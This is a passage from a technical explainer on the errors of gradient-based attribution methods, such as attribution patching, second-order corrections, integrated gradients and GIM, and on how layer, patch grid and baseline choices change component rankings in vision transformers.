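Suppose the output is y = a² and the activation a is 3. Setting a to zero takes y from 9 to 0, a change of −9. The gradient at a = 3 is 6 and the step to zero is −3, so the linear estimate is −18, twice the true change.

The next term of the Taylor expansion is half the second derivative times the square of the step, which here is ½ × 2 × 9 = 9. Adding it to the linear estimate gives −9, which is exact because a quadratic has no further terms.

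Attention contains squares like this one. An attention head multiplies a query, computed from the token that receives information, by a key, computed from the token that supplies it, and both can depend on the same earlier activation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an activation of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15. Removing the activation lowers their product from 180 to 0, but the gradient estimate of that drop is 360. The paper's correction halves the gradient at such products, as AttnLRP does.

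Edin and colleagues call this an oversimplification, because one component may contribute more to the query than to the key. If a component affects only the query, the product is linear in it, so the plain gradient gives the correct 180 and halving the gradient gives 90.

### Correcting with second derivatives

Zhang and Wang, in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a more general correction. They split the error of the linear estimate into two terms:

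Δ − ∇M · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

Δ is the measured change in the output M, δ is the change in the part's activation, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the entries of that activation. The remainder Φ grows at most with the cube of the size of δ, provided H does not change too abruptly between the original and changed activations.

Their reliability score compares the missing second-order term with the estimate:

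R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|).

For y = a² at a = 3, R is 18 / 36 = 0.5, so the missing term is half the size of the estimate. When R is close to 1, the missing term could roughly cancel the estimate or double it.

Two backward passes are enough to compute the correction, without the full Hessian. The first computes the gradient and keeps a record of the calculation. The second differentiates the product of the gradient and δ, which gives Hδ, and multiplying that by δ gives the correction term. This takes about three times as much computation as one backward pass. On Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, it took 2.2 seconds per prompt instead of 0.8.

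The curvature can arise anywhere downstream of the part, so the curvature of the part's own activation function, though easier to compute, is not enough to correct the linear estimate. For example, if a = 1 and later layers compute y = (3a)², the local curvature is zero, yet the linear estimate is −18 for a true change of −9. Zhang and Wang measured both curvatures in three families of models. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

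The next table gives their median relative errors, measured against activation patching.

| Part scored | Model | Linear estimate | With second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | GPT-2 Small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Attention heads | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Neurons before the activation function | GPT-2 Small | 32.8% | 12.1% |
| Neurons before the activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
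| Neurons after the activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |

Scoring a neuron after its activation function reduces the error more than the correction does. In Pythia-410M, the error is 4.3% when neurons are scored after the function without the correction, and 11.7% when they are scored before it with the correction. Kramár and colleagues also score neurons after the function in *AtP*. They point out that this choice makes no difference to an actual intervention but makes the remaining calculation more linear. The large errors for the residual stream and whole layers suggest that the linear estimate works better for small parts of a model than for large ones.

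The medians cover all parts, including the majority that no one would examine. Zhang and Wang also report the average error on the five attention heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. In the first task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the second input has one name changed. In the second task, the model completes a factual statement, and in the third, it completes a year so that it is later than one mentioned earlier.

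| Task and model | Linear estimate | One correction | Correction in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
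| Greater number, GPT-2 | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |

On these heads, a single correction helps much less than one would expect from the medians, and for names in Pythia-410M it more than doubles the error. The error grows there because the step is too large. For y = a³, when a goes from 3 to 0, the true change is −27 and the linear estimate is −81. The second-order term adds 81, so the corrected estimate is 0, which would wrongly imply that the part has no effect.

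Splitting the step into K smaller ones and correcting each reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². With two steps, the estimate for the cubic is −20.25, and the error falls from 27 to 6.75. Five steps take ten backward passes, which the table shows are usually worth running when one correction is not enough.

Even with five steps, most of the error on the factual tasks remains. This is puzzling, because the integrated gradients in the table move one head at a time and must converge to the measured effect as the number of steps grows. Either ten steps are too few, or something other than curvature makes the estimates differ from the measurements.

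The reliability score is useful mainly as a warning. In a sample of 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of the sample, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. It also flagged a head in GPT-2 that had a measured effect of 0.765 and a linear estimate of 0.174. The estimate ranked the head 27th of 144, but its true rank was 7th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

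Zhang and Wang keep the computation small by taking one Hessian product for all the parts together. Each part's correction then includes half of its interactions with the other parts. In the earlier example, the product of 2 and 3, both uncorrected scores are 6, which is how much the output drops when either factor is removed, but the joint correction reduces both scores to 3. Leaving out the interactions requires a separate Hessian product for each part, so the computation grows with the number of parts.

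Most replacements in these experiments used matched inputs, but zero ablation, which corresponds to plain activation times gradient, gave similar results. One correction reduced the median error from 13.2% to 2.2% for names in GPT-2 and from 19.2% to 4.1% for facts in Gemma-2-2B.

The results do not carry over to VGG-16 or ResNet-50. These networks are piecewise linear, so the Hessian of a logit is zero almost everywhere and the correction adds nothing. Deng and colleagues note that such networks aren't differentiable everywhere and suggest reasoning about a version with a smooth replacement for the ReLU. Vision transformers have smooth curvature in their GELUs, softmaxes and normalization steps, so the correction could help them.

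### Saturation and redundancy

Let y = min(1, a), with a = 3. The output is 1 and stays there until a falls below 1. The gradient at a = 3 is therefore 0, and so is the score, although setting a to zero lowers the output by 1. The second derivative is also 0, so a second-order correction leaves the score unchanged. Zhang and Wang treat the reliability score as infinite when the estimate is zero, so their procedure would flag this part but not correct its score.

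Integrated gradients can correct it, because the average slope between 0 and 3 is 1/3, which gives the correct score of 1. With too few steps, the method can miss much of the short section between 0 and 1, where the output slopes. Five second-order corrections, taken at a = 3, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6, give 0.6 because the slope is nonzero only at the last point.

Two parts can also saturate the output together, as in the earlier example of a dog's two ears, where one ear is enough. If y = min(1, a + b) and a = b = 1, both gradients are 0, so both parts score 0. These scores are correct for single removals, because removing either part leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

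If both parts move from the baseline together, integrated gradients gives each a score of 0.5, the average of a slope of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The two scores add up to the effect of removing both parts, but neither equals the effect of removing its part alone. A second-order correction at (1, 1) is zero because the function is flat there.

If integrated gradients moves one part at a time and holds the other at 1, both scores return to 0. Zhang and Wang use this version because it converges on the effect of removing one part alone, whereas circuit studies usually move everything at once. Two papers can therefore report "integrated gradients" for the same heads but rank redundant ones very differently.

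In the bias-free ReLU networks described earlier, the version that moves all parts at once from a zero baseline gives the same scores as input times gradient, so it can't correct the linear estimate.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found redundancy in small transformers trained to reverse or sort sequences of numbers. Each model had 16 attention heads and four MLP layers. Ye ranked these 20 components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and then by how much accuracy fell when mean ablation removed each one. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting, and in one of the ten sorting models it was −0.18.

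This ranking uses the norm of the weight gradients instead of gradient times activation, so the study applies to attribution scores only by analogy. The norm also has no sign, and it measures the effect of changing the weights rather than the effect of removing a component's output.

The clearest evidence of redundancy comes from components that ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting models, removing one of these components lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the single removals predict, but this compares it with the average single loss, and the natural prediction is the sum of the single losses. If each model had two to four such components, that sum would be about 6 to 12 points, and the joint loss would be roughly four to seven times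 as large. The joint loss also varied between models, from 10 to 73 points.

The gradient ranked these redundant components too high compared with single ablation, whereas in the example above both measures are zero. Redundant components can therefore have either a large gradient or none. Removing the top two overvalued components lowered the sorting models' scores by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 points for the two most undervalued ones, although Ye calls the impact of the overvalued components negligible. Components that are unimportant individually may therefore matter when removed together.

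Kramár and colleagues describe a test that can reveal such pairs. It patches many random subsets of units and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given unit with that of subsets that do not. They use it to set an upper limit on the effects their ranking might have missed, assuming that effects roughly add up. Redundant units violate that assumption, but here the violation helps reveal them. If each subset includes each unit with probability one half, a and b in the example both score 0.5, because half of the subsets that contain one also contain the other.

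### Attention that saturates or compensates

The softmax is nearly flat when one attention weight is close to 1 or 0. Suppose a token attends to two patches, and the first patch's raw score is 5 higher than the second's, which gives the first a weight of 0.993. Patching the first patch's key lowers its score by 10, and its weight falls to 0.007. The slope at the start is 0.993 × 0.007, or about 0.0066, so the linear estimate of the change in weight is −0.066. The true change is −0.987, about 15 times larger.

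Kramár and colleagues found many keys and queries with large measured effects but low gradient scores in Pythia-12B, a larger model in the same family. They correct this by recalculating the softmax with the patched key or query, then multiplying the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. Everything after the softmax remains a linear estimate. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes, and the correction accounted for most of the improvement on attention parts.

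They also found that the estimate can fail when effects cancel. A unit can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. A 10% error in the indirect effect can make it −9.9, which reduces the estimated total to 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes the scores each time, and averages their absolute values.

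GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the passes share intermediate results, and it loses the sign of the score. In one test, the three neurons it helped most had ratios of direct effect to total effect of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two ratios fit the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel, but the third neuron had no direct effect to cancel. GradDrop also helps less when scores are averaged over many inputs, because cancellation depends on the particular input.

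A softmax can hide redundancy even when no single weight is close to 1. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Suppose a token attends to three positions with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. If the first raw score drops sharply, its weight moves to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. If the first two scores both drop, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0.

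The gradient for one raw score shows why it misses this. If sⱼ is the weight on position j and gⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, then

∂y/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ).

In the example, the first two positions have g = 1, so their difference is zero, and the third has a weight of zero. The gradient for each of the first two pre-softmax scores is therefore zero, even though the gradient for each weight is 1. TransMM multiplies weights by their gradients, so in this layer it would still give each of the first two positions 0.5. The failure affects attributions that are passed back through the softmax to the queries and keys. It probably occurs in vision transformers too, since neighbouring patches of the same fur should supply similar values, but the tests used only text.

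Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) flattens the softmax during the backward pass by computing its gradients at a higher temperature. If the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, doubling the temperature changes them to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The third position then has enough weight for its different value to affect the gradient. GIM also halves gradients at products and treats the normalization scale as a constant.

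Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. On a benchmark that measures how well a model performs when it keeps only its top-scoring connections, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients and 0.93 for the plain gradient. On a second measure, which ranks connections by absolute score, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients. Its advantage may therefore come mainly from better distinguishing positive scores from negative ones.

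The softmax change seems to contribute less than the other two. For Gemma-2-2B on yes/no questions, one measure of faithfulness (higher is better) was 0.59 for the full method, 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the fixed normalization scale, and 0.09 without the halving. Most of GIM's benefit on this task came from corrections unrelated to self-repair, though the pattern varies between models and datasets.

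Zhang and Wang measured errors on the top five heads and found GIM worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the names task in GPT-2, GIM's error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for plain attribution patching. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, which used a different measure, GIM reduced the error on heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because GIM estimates what happens when interacting attention scores change together, while Zhang and Wang's test changes one head at a time.

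### Noisy gradients

A gradient can also be unrepresentative because the output oscillates on a small scale. For example, if y = a + 0.1 sin(50a) and a = 1, setting a to zero lowers y by 0.97. But the gradient at a = 1 is 5.8, and at nearby values of a it ranges from −4 to 6, so the score could be several times too large or have the wrong sign.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

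g̅ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ).

Deng and colleagues describe it as averaging the gradients of neighbouring samples, which improves saliency maps considerably. In the example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 averages out the wiggles and gives an expected gradient of 1.00. Multiplying this by the activation gives a score close to the true 0.97. But with 50 noisy copies, the average gradient would still typically be off by about 0.5, and each copy needs its own forward and backward pass.

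Averaging does not correct the other failures. For y = a² at a = 3, the noise raises the gradient as often as it lowers it, so the average gradient stays at 6 and the estimate at −18. For y = min(1, a) at a = 3, every slightly noisy copy lies on the flat part, so the average gradient is 0. A smoother map is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

### Choosing a repair

An alternative to adding a second-order term is to take the gradient halfway between the activation and its baseline. For y = a² with a = 3 and a baseline of 0, the gradient at the midpoint is 3, and multiplying it by the change in activation, −3, gives exactly −9. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the second-order error vanishes at the midpoint if the output is smooth enough. They use this result to analyze language models and do not propose it as a way to rank parts. For y = a³ at a = 3, the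 midpoint estimate is −20.25, which is closer to the true change of −27 than the second-order correction's estimate of 0.

The midpoint estimate can also fail. For y = min(1, a) at a = 3, the gradient at the midpoint, 1.5, is still zero. Exact single effects also require a separate forward and backward pass for each part, because each part is moved to its own midpoint while the others stay in place. Moving a whole layer to its midpoint at once takes only one more pair of passes, but for the product of 2 and 3 it gives scores of 3 and 3, the same as the joint second-order correction.

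Relevance rules avoid the additional passes by changing the backward pass. *RelP* (2025) applies such rules to attribution patching. In tests on eight language models, its scores were closer to activation patching results than plain gradient scores were, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. Those are among the parts where Zhang and Wang found the largest errors. Zhang and Wang did not include RelP in their comparison, so it is unclear whether it matches a second-order correction. The rules also lack the correction's guarantee that the error shrinks as the steps get smaller.

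| Repair | What it fixes | What it leaves | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order correction | Moderate curvature | Flat regions, and large steps, where it can overshoot | About 3 times one backward pass |
| Second-order correction in K steps | Stronger curvature, and flat regions if some steps land beyond them | Redundancy | K times as much |
| Midpoint gradient | Second-order curvature | Flat regions that reach the midpoint | One more forward and backward pass per part, or per layer if its parts move together |
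| Integrated gradients, one part at a time | Curvature and saturation | Redundancy | One forward and backward pass per step, for each part |
| Integrated gradients, all parts together | Saturation, with the joint effect shared between redundant parts | Mismatch with single removals | One forward and backward pass per step |
| Recalculated softmax | Saturated attention | Curvature after the softmax | Less than 2 forward passes |
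| GIM | Attention self-repair and double counting | Mismatch with single removals | One modified backward pass |
| Relevance rules, as in *RelP* | Double counting and the effects of normalization | No general bound on the error | One modified backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | Noise | Curvature and saturation | One forward and backward pass per copy |

The table applies when the scores are used to make a shortlist, and someone then checks the top parts by patching them. Kramár and colleagues point out that this check catches parts that ranked too high but misses those that ranked too low, because they are never patched. Estimating a true effect of −9 as −18 therefore does less harm than giving a part that matters a score of 0, so saturation deserves more attention than curvature, even where it causes fewer errors.

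Some of these repairs take more computation than directly measuring the effect of each part. Applying ten-step integrated gradients to one head at a time takes 1,440 forward and backward passes for the 144 heads of ViT-Base, while ablating each head in turn takes 144 forward passes and gives the exact effects. For the model's 36,864 neurons, repairs that handle all parts at once make more sense. Integrated gradients along a joint path is the simplest of these for finding parts that matter together.

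## How the ranking depends on the layer, the patch grid and the baseline

Even an exact measurement of every part's effect gives a ranking for only one layer, one patch grid and one baseline. Changing any of the three can reorder the patches or units for the same model and image. The choice of layer can also make all the scores zero, and in a vision transformer this happens at the places where someone used to convolutional networks would look first.

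### Two places where the scores vanish

Take a ViT-Base that computes its logits from the class token alone. Let z₀ be the class token after the last block (a block is one attention step and one MLP step), and let z₁ to z₁₉₆ be the patch tokens. The "dog" logit is

F = w · LN(z₀) + b,

where w and b belong to the final linear map and LN is layer normalization, the step that rescales a token to a fixed spread. No patch token appears in this formula, so ∂F/∂zᵢ = 0 for every patch, and every patch scores zero against any baseline. These scores are correct, since deleting a patch token at this point would change nothing, but they are useless as a map of the image.

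The last block's attention step still passes information from the patches to the class token. It normalizes each token xᵢ to nᵢ = LN(xᵢ) and gives the class token a mixture computed from the nᵢ, so the gradient with respect to nᵢ is generally not zero. Nishankar and colleagues therefore compute Grad-CAM for ViT-B/16 at this input normalization. Swin averages its final tokens, so each of them has a gradient and Grad-CAM can use them directly.

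The second case concerns the class token just before the final normalization. Written out,

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − x̄) / √(v + ε) + β,

where x̄ and v are the mean and variance of the token's 768 numbers, γ and β are learned, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If we ignore ε, multiplying x by any positive α multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by α, so F(αx) = F(x). Differentiating with respect to α and setting α to 1 gives

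Σ xₖ · ∂F/∂xₖ = 0.

Without ε, a token's scores before the normalization add up to 0 by Euler's theorem, because rescaling the token doesn't change the logit. In the bias-free networks discussed earlier, the output F grows in proportion to the input, so the same theorem gives a sum of F. With ε included, the sum is L · ε / (v + ε), where L is the part of the logit that depends on the token. If L is 10, v is 1 and ε is 10⁻⁶, the token's scores add up to 0.00001, although setting the whole token to zero would lower the logit by 10. Scoring the token after the normalization avoids this problem, because the logit is linear there and the scores add up to the logit minus the constant b.

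The same argument shows why the exact spot in the last block matters. A patch token xᵢ can affect the logit there only through its normalized version nᵢ, so scaling xᵢ has practically no effect and its 768 scores also sum to almost zero. Moving the measurement from the output of the normalization to its input turns an informative patch map into a blank one. (Grad-CAM averages the gradients over patches before multiplying, so its map doesn't cancel in this way.)

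### Why each layer needs its own ranking

In a bias-free VGG-16, the scores in each convolutional layer add up to the same logit, but the layers differ in size. The first has 64 channels of 224 by 224 values, about 3.2 million values in total, while the last has 512 channels and 100,352 values. The average score per value is therefore 32 times larger in the last layer, but the average score per channel is 8 times larger in the first. A single ranking of raw scores from all layers would thus favour late layers if it ranks values and early layers if it ranks channels.

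Pooling layers into one ranking also lists the same evidence repeatedly. The residual stream carries a patch token from layer 6 to layer 7 largely unchanged, so one dog's ear can put both versions near the top. The measured effects of removing single units are all in logits, so one can compare them across layers, keeping in mind that they overlap. But gradient estimates of these effects have errors that vary with depth. Marks and colleagues, for example, found underestimates near the input of a language model. It is safer to rank within each layer and measure the effects of removing the top-ranked parts before comparing layers.

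### What layer comparisons have found

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares Grad-CAM maps of one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier at every layer of a ViT-B/16. Within each layer, the researchers took activations from six places, including the normalized tokens, the attention weights and the MLP output. They weighted the channels either by the average gradient over patch tokens or by the class token's gradient. Adding the class token's raw attention in each layer gives 156 maps, all for one image, one class and one model.

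Some of the maps concentrated on the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from intermediate layers often looked more plausible than those from the final layer. Final-layer maps weighted by patch gradients could be nearly blank, as the derivation predicts. Weighting by the class token's gradient can fill in a blank final map, but this doesn't make the map more accurate. This weighting multiplies each patch token by the gradient of a different token, so a patch can score high at a point in the network where removing it would change nothing.

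This comparison is visual and covers one image, and a plausible map isn't necessarily faithful. Wall and colleagues give no rank correlations or top-k overlaps between layers, and such figures seem to be missing for vision transformers generally. The choice of layer can change the top of the ranking, but it's unclear how often or how much it does so on typical images.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared rankings of image regions for a small vision transformer on WM-811K, a dataset of semiconductor wafer maps. Its test deletes the highest-ranked regions first, and lower scores are better. Grad-CAM at the last encoder layer scored 0.492, no better than a random order at 0.480. The class token's attention in the final layer scored 0.367, and attention rollout, which combines all layers, scored 0.221. The paper attributes Grad-CAM's poor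 score to a mismatch between the method and the architecture. But the code may have taken its activations from the output of the last layer. Every patch gradient would then be zero, which would be a simpler explanation for the near-random score.

Stating the layer may not be enough to make a result reproducible. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much small changes to the input alter a Grad-CAM map on ViT-B/16. They got 1.94 in their main benchmark but 0.27 in a rerun on 100 images with a minimal reimplementation. They attribute the difference to the software and the target layer, although they describe both runs as targeting the input normalization of the last block.

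Combining several layers avoids having to choose one. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) computes a separate map for each of the last few layers and adds the maps, on the grounds that information about the class concentrates there. The result depends less on any single layer, but the user must now choose how many layers to include, and layers with larger scores count for more in the sum.

### When a token no longer stands for its patch

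Attention has mixed the tokens by the late layers, so a late layer can provide good evidence for the class without showing where in the image that evidence is. Han and colleagues found late-layer latents that were active away from the patches that caused them. These latents often stood for abstract or compound concepts, such as "three" or "knight in armour", which no single patch contains.

A few tokens lose their connection to the image much more completely. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) examined DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. In the largest model, 2.37% of the patch tokens had norms (vector lengths) roughly ten times those of the others. These artifact tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

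Darcet and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on single tokens to test what information they contained. The classifiers predicted a patch's position correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% from an artifact token. Artifact tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but they were far better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 79.1% with one artifact token and 17.1% with one ordinary token. They conclude that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the entire image. If such a token gets a high score, the map may highlight a patch of sky when the evidence came from a dog elsewhere in the image.

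In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis and found these tokens in smaller models too, including the small version of DeiT3, a supervised classifier, and the base version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They also found bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2-Large at tokens with ordinary norms, so checking the norms doesn't catch every misleading spot.

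*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) shows that the positions of artifact tokens are arbitrary. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, fewer than ten neurons in the layer 6 MLP had consistently large activations on these tokens. Using a small set of such neurons, Jiang and colleagues could make artifact tokens appear wherever they chose, even in the shape of a heart. When they moved the large activations to an extra token outside the image, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The same content can therefore be on one patch, on another or on none without affecting accuracy, so its position is not evidence about the image.

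Attention-based methods rank artifact tokens high because the class token attends to them strongly, but gradient methods may rank them low. *DEX-AR* (2026), a method for models that generate text about images, suppressed these spots in its example images because the gradient for the predicted word was negligible there. Normalization may be one reason, as argued earlier. If a token is much longer than anything later blocks add to it, scaling it hardly changes its normalized versions, so its summed score is close to zero whatever it contains.

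*DEX-AR* infers from the negligible gradient that these tokens are irrelevant to the prediction, but that doesn't follow. Jiang and colleagues found that silencing the responsible neurons, rather than moving their activity elsewhere, lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%. A map of the image should give such a token a low gradient score, since the patch of sky isn't evidence for "dog", but that score can badly underestimate how much the model depends on the token.

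Darcet and colleagues propose adding register tokens, extra learned tokens that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. In models trained with them, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and a single register was enough to remove the visible artifacts. The cleaner maps usually helped a method that finds objects without labels. On one dataset, its success rate rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with OpenCLIP.

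Registers move the stored information out of the patches, but they don't return it to the patches it came from. Lappe (2025) found in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* that information from the registers dominates the overall output of large models. The cleaner attention maps therefore don't accurately show how local image information enters the output, and the class token causes a similar problem in models without registers. A map of patch scores leaves out the scores of the registers and the class token, so it should be reported with their share of the total.

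Scoring registers one at a time may not reveal that share. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) replaced the registers of a small DINOv2 model with their averages at layer 8. Replacing one of the four lowered the similarity to the original output by about 0.01, but replacing two lowered it by about 0.50. Each register would therefore score almost nothing alone, as with the dog's two ears.

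Varma and colleagues also switched off the five most active autoencoder latents in each kind of token, which lowered the similarity by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for artifact tokens. This is weak evidence about how the two kinds of token differ. Switching off the bottom five register latents lowered the similarity by 47.05%, so the choice of latents hardly mattered. The "artifact" tokens may also not have been real artifacts, because they were the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms in a small model without registers, and Darcet and colleagues had found artifact tokens only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2.

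### The patch grid

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 by 14 patches in ViT-B/16 and 7 by 7 in ViT-B/32. Swin starts with smaller patches but merges them, so its last layer also has a 7 by 7 grid. The top five patches cover 2.6% of the image on a 14 by 14 grid and 10.2% on a 7 by 7 grid. A fair comparison would use equal areas, for example the top twenty of 196 patches against the top five of 49. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are also separately trained models, so a difference between their rankings can't be attributed to the grid alone.

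One can isolate the grid's effect by computing pixel scores once and adding them up within squares of different sizes. With signed sums, the score of each 32 by 32 pixel square equals the total of its four 16 by 16 squares, but the ranking can still change. Suppose the four small squares score 6, −6, 1 and 1. The first ranks highest on the fine grid, but the large square scores only 2 and ranks below a neighbour whose four squares score 1, 1, 1 and 0.

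An object can also drop in the ranking because a grid line runs through it. If a dog's ear contributes 8 and its nose contributes 5, the ear ranks higher when it lies within one square. When it lies across the corner of four squares, each may score 2 and rank below the nose. With pixel scores, shifting the grid by half a square is an easy way to check whether the top regions stay the same. Shifting the image instead gives a vision transformer different patches to process, so the scores themselves may change.

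Summing and averaging patch scores rank regions in the same order on a grid of equal squares, but can rank them differently when regions differ in size. A sky of 100 patches that score 0.1 each has a sum of 10, and an eye that fills one patch and scores 4 has a sum of 4, so the sky ranks higher by sum but lower by average. The sum is better for measuring a region's total contribution, and the average for finding where evidence is densest. Averages are also noisier for small regions. If the patch scores were only independent noise, the average of a single patch would have ten times the standard deviation of the average of 100, so small regions would fill both ends of the ranking by chance.

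Enlarging the patch map to the size of the photograph adds no information. Nishankar and colleagues attributed the square blocks in the Grad-CAM maps of Swin and two other models to enlarging 7 by 7 grids 32 times. They also warn that a measure of how concentrated the scores are can make a coarse map look more selective than a fine one because its squares are larger. Interpolation smooths the block edges, but any ranking of pixels within a square then depends on the interpolation.

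Software often also rescales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. A final-layer map whose scores differ only by rounding errors would then look as vivid as one with strong evidence, so the range before rescaling should accompany the picture.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, avoided the patch grid by training a separate network to produce pixel-level maps for ViT-B/16 and other classifiers. In their examples, these maps follow object outlines much more closely than enlarged patch maps do. They trained the network by hiding and revealing image regions of varying sizes, so that it would not adapt to one fixed grid. Because the maps come from a network trained to rank regions, they aren't direct readings of the classifier's gradients.

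### Choosing what absence means

Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on every image and a gradient of 2. It scores (5 − 0) × 2 = 10 against a baseline of zero, and (5 − 5) × 2 = 0 against its own average. Both scores are right. The first is the amount the logit would drop if the unit were silenced and the slope held, and the second is zero because the unit's activation doesn't distinguish this image from any other. The neurons that produce artifact tokens may be a real example of units that the model depends on for reasons unrelated to a particular class.

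The next table adds two more units and a third baseline, their activations on a matched image.

| | Activation | Average activation | Activation on matched image | Gradient | Score against zero | Score against average | Score against matched image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Unit C | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

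The units rank A, B, C against a baseline of zero and C, B, A against the average, while B ranks first against the matched image. Unit C is inactive on this photograph, so its score against zero is zero. But C usually lowers the "dog" logit, so its inactivity here raises the logit by 6 compared with an average image. Changing the baseline b changes only the term b · g in the score (a − b) · g, so one backward pass on the image is enough to compare many baselines.

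The choice of baseline also affects the class token's total score before the final normalization. The score against a zero baseline, x · g, is practically zero there, so the score against an average token m is about −m · g, which need not be zero.

Image preprocessing often makes a pixel value of zero represent the average colour instead of black. Nishankar and colleagues follow the usual practice for ImageNet, which scales the red channel to between 0 and 1, subtracts 0.485 and divides by 0.229. Zero then represents the average red, and black becomes −2.12. Plain input times gradient on such an image uses the average colour as its baseline, so a patch of exactly that colour scores zero even if it is part of a dog the model is identifying. With a black baseline, a black dog's pixels score zero even if the model depends on them heavily.

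Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline avoids treating one colour as missing input. The copy keeps the colours and rough layout, so the score measures the contribution of fine detail such as texture and edges. For internal units, the baseline is their activations when the model runs on the blurred image.

| Baseline | Question the score answers | What it can miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
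| Zero activation | What would change if this part were silent? | It gives credit to parts that the model needs on every image |
| Average activation | What does this part's value here add to its usual value? | It gives no credit to constant parts, and the average may be a value the part never takes |
| Blurred image | What does fine detail contribute? | It gives little credit to colour and rough shape |
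| Matched image | Which parts carry the difference between these two images? | It gives no credit to anything the images share |

Using a matched image as the baseline gives the most specific result, but good pairs are harder to find for images than for text. Two prompts that differ in one landmark line up word by word, but photographs of a dog and a cat usually don't line up patch by patch, so subtracting activations at the same position may compare an ear with a piece of carpet. Pairs work better when someone edits one object and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, as in the images of black shapes that Huang and Chang used.

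Zero is the natural baseline for choosing units to prune, because pruning sets their activations to zero. The average or a matched image is more suitable for explaining why the model labelled one photograph "dog" and another "cat". If the ranking changes with the baseline, averaging the rankings doesn't help, because each baseline corresponds to a different question. The choice of baseline also affects tests that delete parts of the image. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine baselines on both a ResNet and a vision transformer, and found that such a test's ranking of attribution methods depended too much on the baseline to be reliable.

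### What a report of a ranking must state

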